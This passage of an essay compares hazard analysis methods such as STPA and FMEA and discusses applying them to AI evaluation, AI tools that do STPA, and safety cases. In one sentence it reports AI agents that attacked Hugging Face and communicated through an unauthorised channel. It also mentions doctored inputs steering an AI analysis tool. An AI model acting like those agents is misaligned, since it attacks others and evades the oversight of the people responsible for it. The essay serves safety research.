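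*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found little difference between the two methods when both were applied to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 common to both, for a total of 30 different hazards. The first author did the STPA himself. There was no accident to check the lists against, so nobody can say which of the hazards found by only one method mattered most.

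The two methods agreed more than the two English hospital teams did, even though both teams used FMEA. The teams' lists of 50 failures had only 17 in common. The systems were very different, but the contrast suggests that who does an analysis may matter at least as much as which method they use.

The count also doesn't show how specifically the analysts described causes. In the FMEA, they attributed most hazards to software, which critics say the method handles badly, but they often listed the cause as just a "SW defect", which gives a programmer little idea of what to prevent. Leveson similarly calls fault-tree boxes labelled "Software Fails" useless and misleading, because the software in most software-related accidents did what its engineers intended. The STPA list also included vague causes, such as "malfunctioning of sensors", but some were more specific, such as a delayed signal or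 a controller with incomplete information about the car.

Other reports favour STPA but give fewer details. Kim says, in slides about subsea equipment, that Japan's space agency tried it on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus additional hazards. This would be stronger evidence for STPA if the analysts had not seen the fault tree first. According to a paper on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, STPA may be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. The paper cites research independent of the method's developers.

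### Objections and replies

STPA can take a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe command can have four kinds of scenario behind it. A system with only five components and 20 commands could therefore have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. By these figures, each command adds up to 16 scenarios, so the work grows linearly with the number of commands, not exponentially as they suggest it might. At 15 minutes a scenario, 320 scenarios would take 80 hours. That is a small effort for a chemical plant, but it may be too much for a small software team that changes its product every week.

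Leveson replies that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than other standard methods, particularly once analysts had some experience. She accepts that nobody has yet properly compared its cost with HAZOP's.

Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson prefers to judge risk by how well the controls enforce the limits. This is reasonable for a program, which has no failure rate as a valve does, but the depot's manager still has to decide whether to spend money on dealing with the pressure surge or on a better switch. One compromise is to find hazards with STPA, then use a fault tree to estimate the likelihood of those that have data.

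STPA also depends on the analysts' judgement. They will find the pressure surge only if they include the distant pump in their diagram, and an analyst who diagrams only the depot would leave it out. A reviewer can spot the omission on the diagram, but may see nothing wrong if everyone shares a false belief, as at Moerdijk.

Leveson says STPA has often been at a disadvantage in published comparisons because the HAZOP teams were experts and the STPA teams were beginners. She may be right, but if every poor result is blamed on inexperienced analysts, no result can count against the method. Researchers could avoid this problem by agreeing on who is qualified before a comparison begins.

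### Looking beyond the AI model

An AI company can test its model much as a manufacturer tests a valve. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a good result shows only that one component meets its specification, even if the test is called a safety test. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two groups apart.) They accept that such tests are necessary, but argue that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safe with making it do its job better.

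Their examples include a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem. The model's developers had been concerned about bias, but did not realise that their choice of measure concealed it.

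Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, focus more on what happens between the model and the user. They say that evaluators usually test either the model alone or the finished product, so they learn little about how the parts affect one another. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party service then classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply based on that classification. The company ends up with a formal report, although the employee may only have had a stressful afternoon.

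Different companies may run the database, the classifier and the model, and each can usually see only its own part. Testing every combination would quickly become impractical, since five components with three settings each can combine in 243 ways. A control diagram could help evaluators choose which combinations to test by showing where one company acts on information from another. Neumann and Singh propose directions for research, but have not yet shown that such audits catch more problems.

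People are part of these systems too. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) imagine an AI that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time, she may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. They list ways such exchanges can go wrong but have not tested whether the list helps designers.

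Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company and concluded that STPA could reveal causes of harm that less structured discussions might miss.

AI agents make the control diagram harder to draw because an agent, unlike a valve with fixed connections, may choose its tools as it works. Analysts also tend to draw only the connections that designers intended, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had exchanged messages through one that nobody had authorised. This incident also suggests a limit to the argument of Kroll and colleagues, who set aside hypothetical dangers from future AI and concentrate on the organisations around a model. The organisation matters, but so does whether the model tends to look for ways around its restrictions, and evaluators can only learn that by studying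 the model.

### AI that analyses hazards

Much of STPA is repetitive, so it is an obvious task to automate. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or less of the AI models' output was correct. In their own tool, people define the hazards and draw the control diagram, a model proposes unsafe control actions and scenarios, and an engineer rejects the bad ones. They report high accuracy, but they tested the tool on an example from the *STPA Handbook*, which is free to download, so the answers may have been in the model's training data. They also measured how many of the model's suggestions the engineer accepted, which does not show how many hazards the model missed.

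An engineer who reviews such a list has the kind of job Bainbridge warned about. The engineer may judge the listed hazards carefully but not think of one that is missing, much as the students in Skitka's experiment often missed events that their aid did not report.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (July 2026) applied STPA to their own AI tool for doing STPA. For every command in a control diagram, the tool creates four blanks, one for each way the command can be unsafe. The AI model must fill each blank or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip any of the four. But the model also draws the diagram, and if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no blanks for that controller's commands.

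The researchers first ran the tool with five different AI models on a car's emergency brakes, a medical pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions identified per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. A longer list may contain repeats and trivial entries, so it is not necessarily better. Still, a fourfold difference with the same tool and systems suggests that the result depends heavily on the person or model doing the analysis.

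Then they analysed the tool itself. Its controllers included the AI model, the program that checks the model's work and the engineer in charge. The hazards included a report issued with unresolved errors, an unrecorded request to the model, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. The researchers used these hazards to derive 21 rules for writing an analysis and eight for running the tool, such as keeping a log and recording the model version used.

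When two advanced models analysed the tool, they covered all eight running rules between them, while two weaker models covered three. The models' instructions already contained the rules, which makes full coverage less impressive. In a more informative run without any rules, the weaker models covered six of the eight, so they could evidently find most of these hazards unprompted. An earlier run had suggested that coverage jumped when the models received the full set of rules, but the researchers reported that the jump disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions.

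The writing rules improved the tool's answers to 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a source or sounding too certain. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with the writing rules. Adding the eight running rules made no measurable difference, but single requests are a poor test of whether somebody keeps a log. The results show that the tool can write more careful reports, but none of the tests checked its findings against real accidents, so whether it finds the hazards that cause them remains unknown.

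### Safety cases and evidence of prevention

After a hazard analysis lists the dangers, somebody has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case, which Mylius describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, can support that decision. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the tank, the overall claim might be that filling it is acceptably safe. A smaller claim might be that the trip works whenever the petrol reaches the switch, with monthly test records as evidence. If nobody has thought of the pressure surge, the argument can be sound at every step and still leave out a serious danger.

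People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official inquiry concluded that the people responsible for checking its safety had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for features that might be unsafe. Leveson considers this typical of checks made after most of the design work, when changes are expensive and people are under strong pressure not to find a serious problem.

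In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before large training runs. This timing avoids part of Leveson's objection, because a company that has not yet spent the money can change its plans more easily. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and the safeguards around the training run. The safeguards are well suited to an analysis of control, which would examine who can stop the run, what they would see if something went wrong, and whether they would see it in time. The forecasts are harder to support, because a larger model may be able to do things that the smaller ones could not.

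No study described here has shown that STPA, wider AI evaluations or safety cases for AI reduce the number of accidents. The closest evidence is of flaws found and corrected. Kim recounts that two people spent three months applying STPA to an American missile defence system that had already been through the standard analyses, and found so many flaws that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Some of those flaws might have caused an accident, but nobody can tell which now that they have been fixed.

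Two Google engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of a service. According to Mylius, Google claims that the work would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had done it at the start. Those incidents had already happened when Google made the claim, so hindsight could have made the link between a flaw and an incident seem clearer than it was.

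Cloud companies could run a much better test, because their services fail often enough to compare incident counts. Suppose a company has 100 similar services that average two serious incidents each a year. It applies STPA to a random half and fixes the problems the analysts find. If the method prevents a third of incidents, the company should expect about 67 among those services over the next year and 100 among the rest, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The company would have to spend the same number of engineering hours on ordinary checks of the other services, or the difference might come only from the extra attention.
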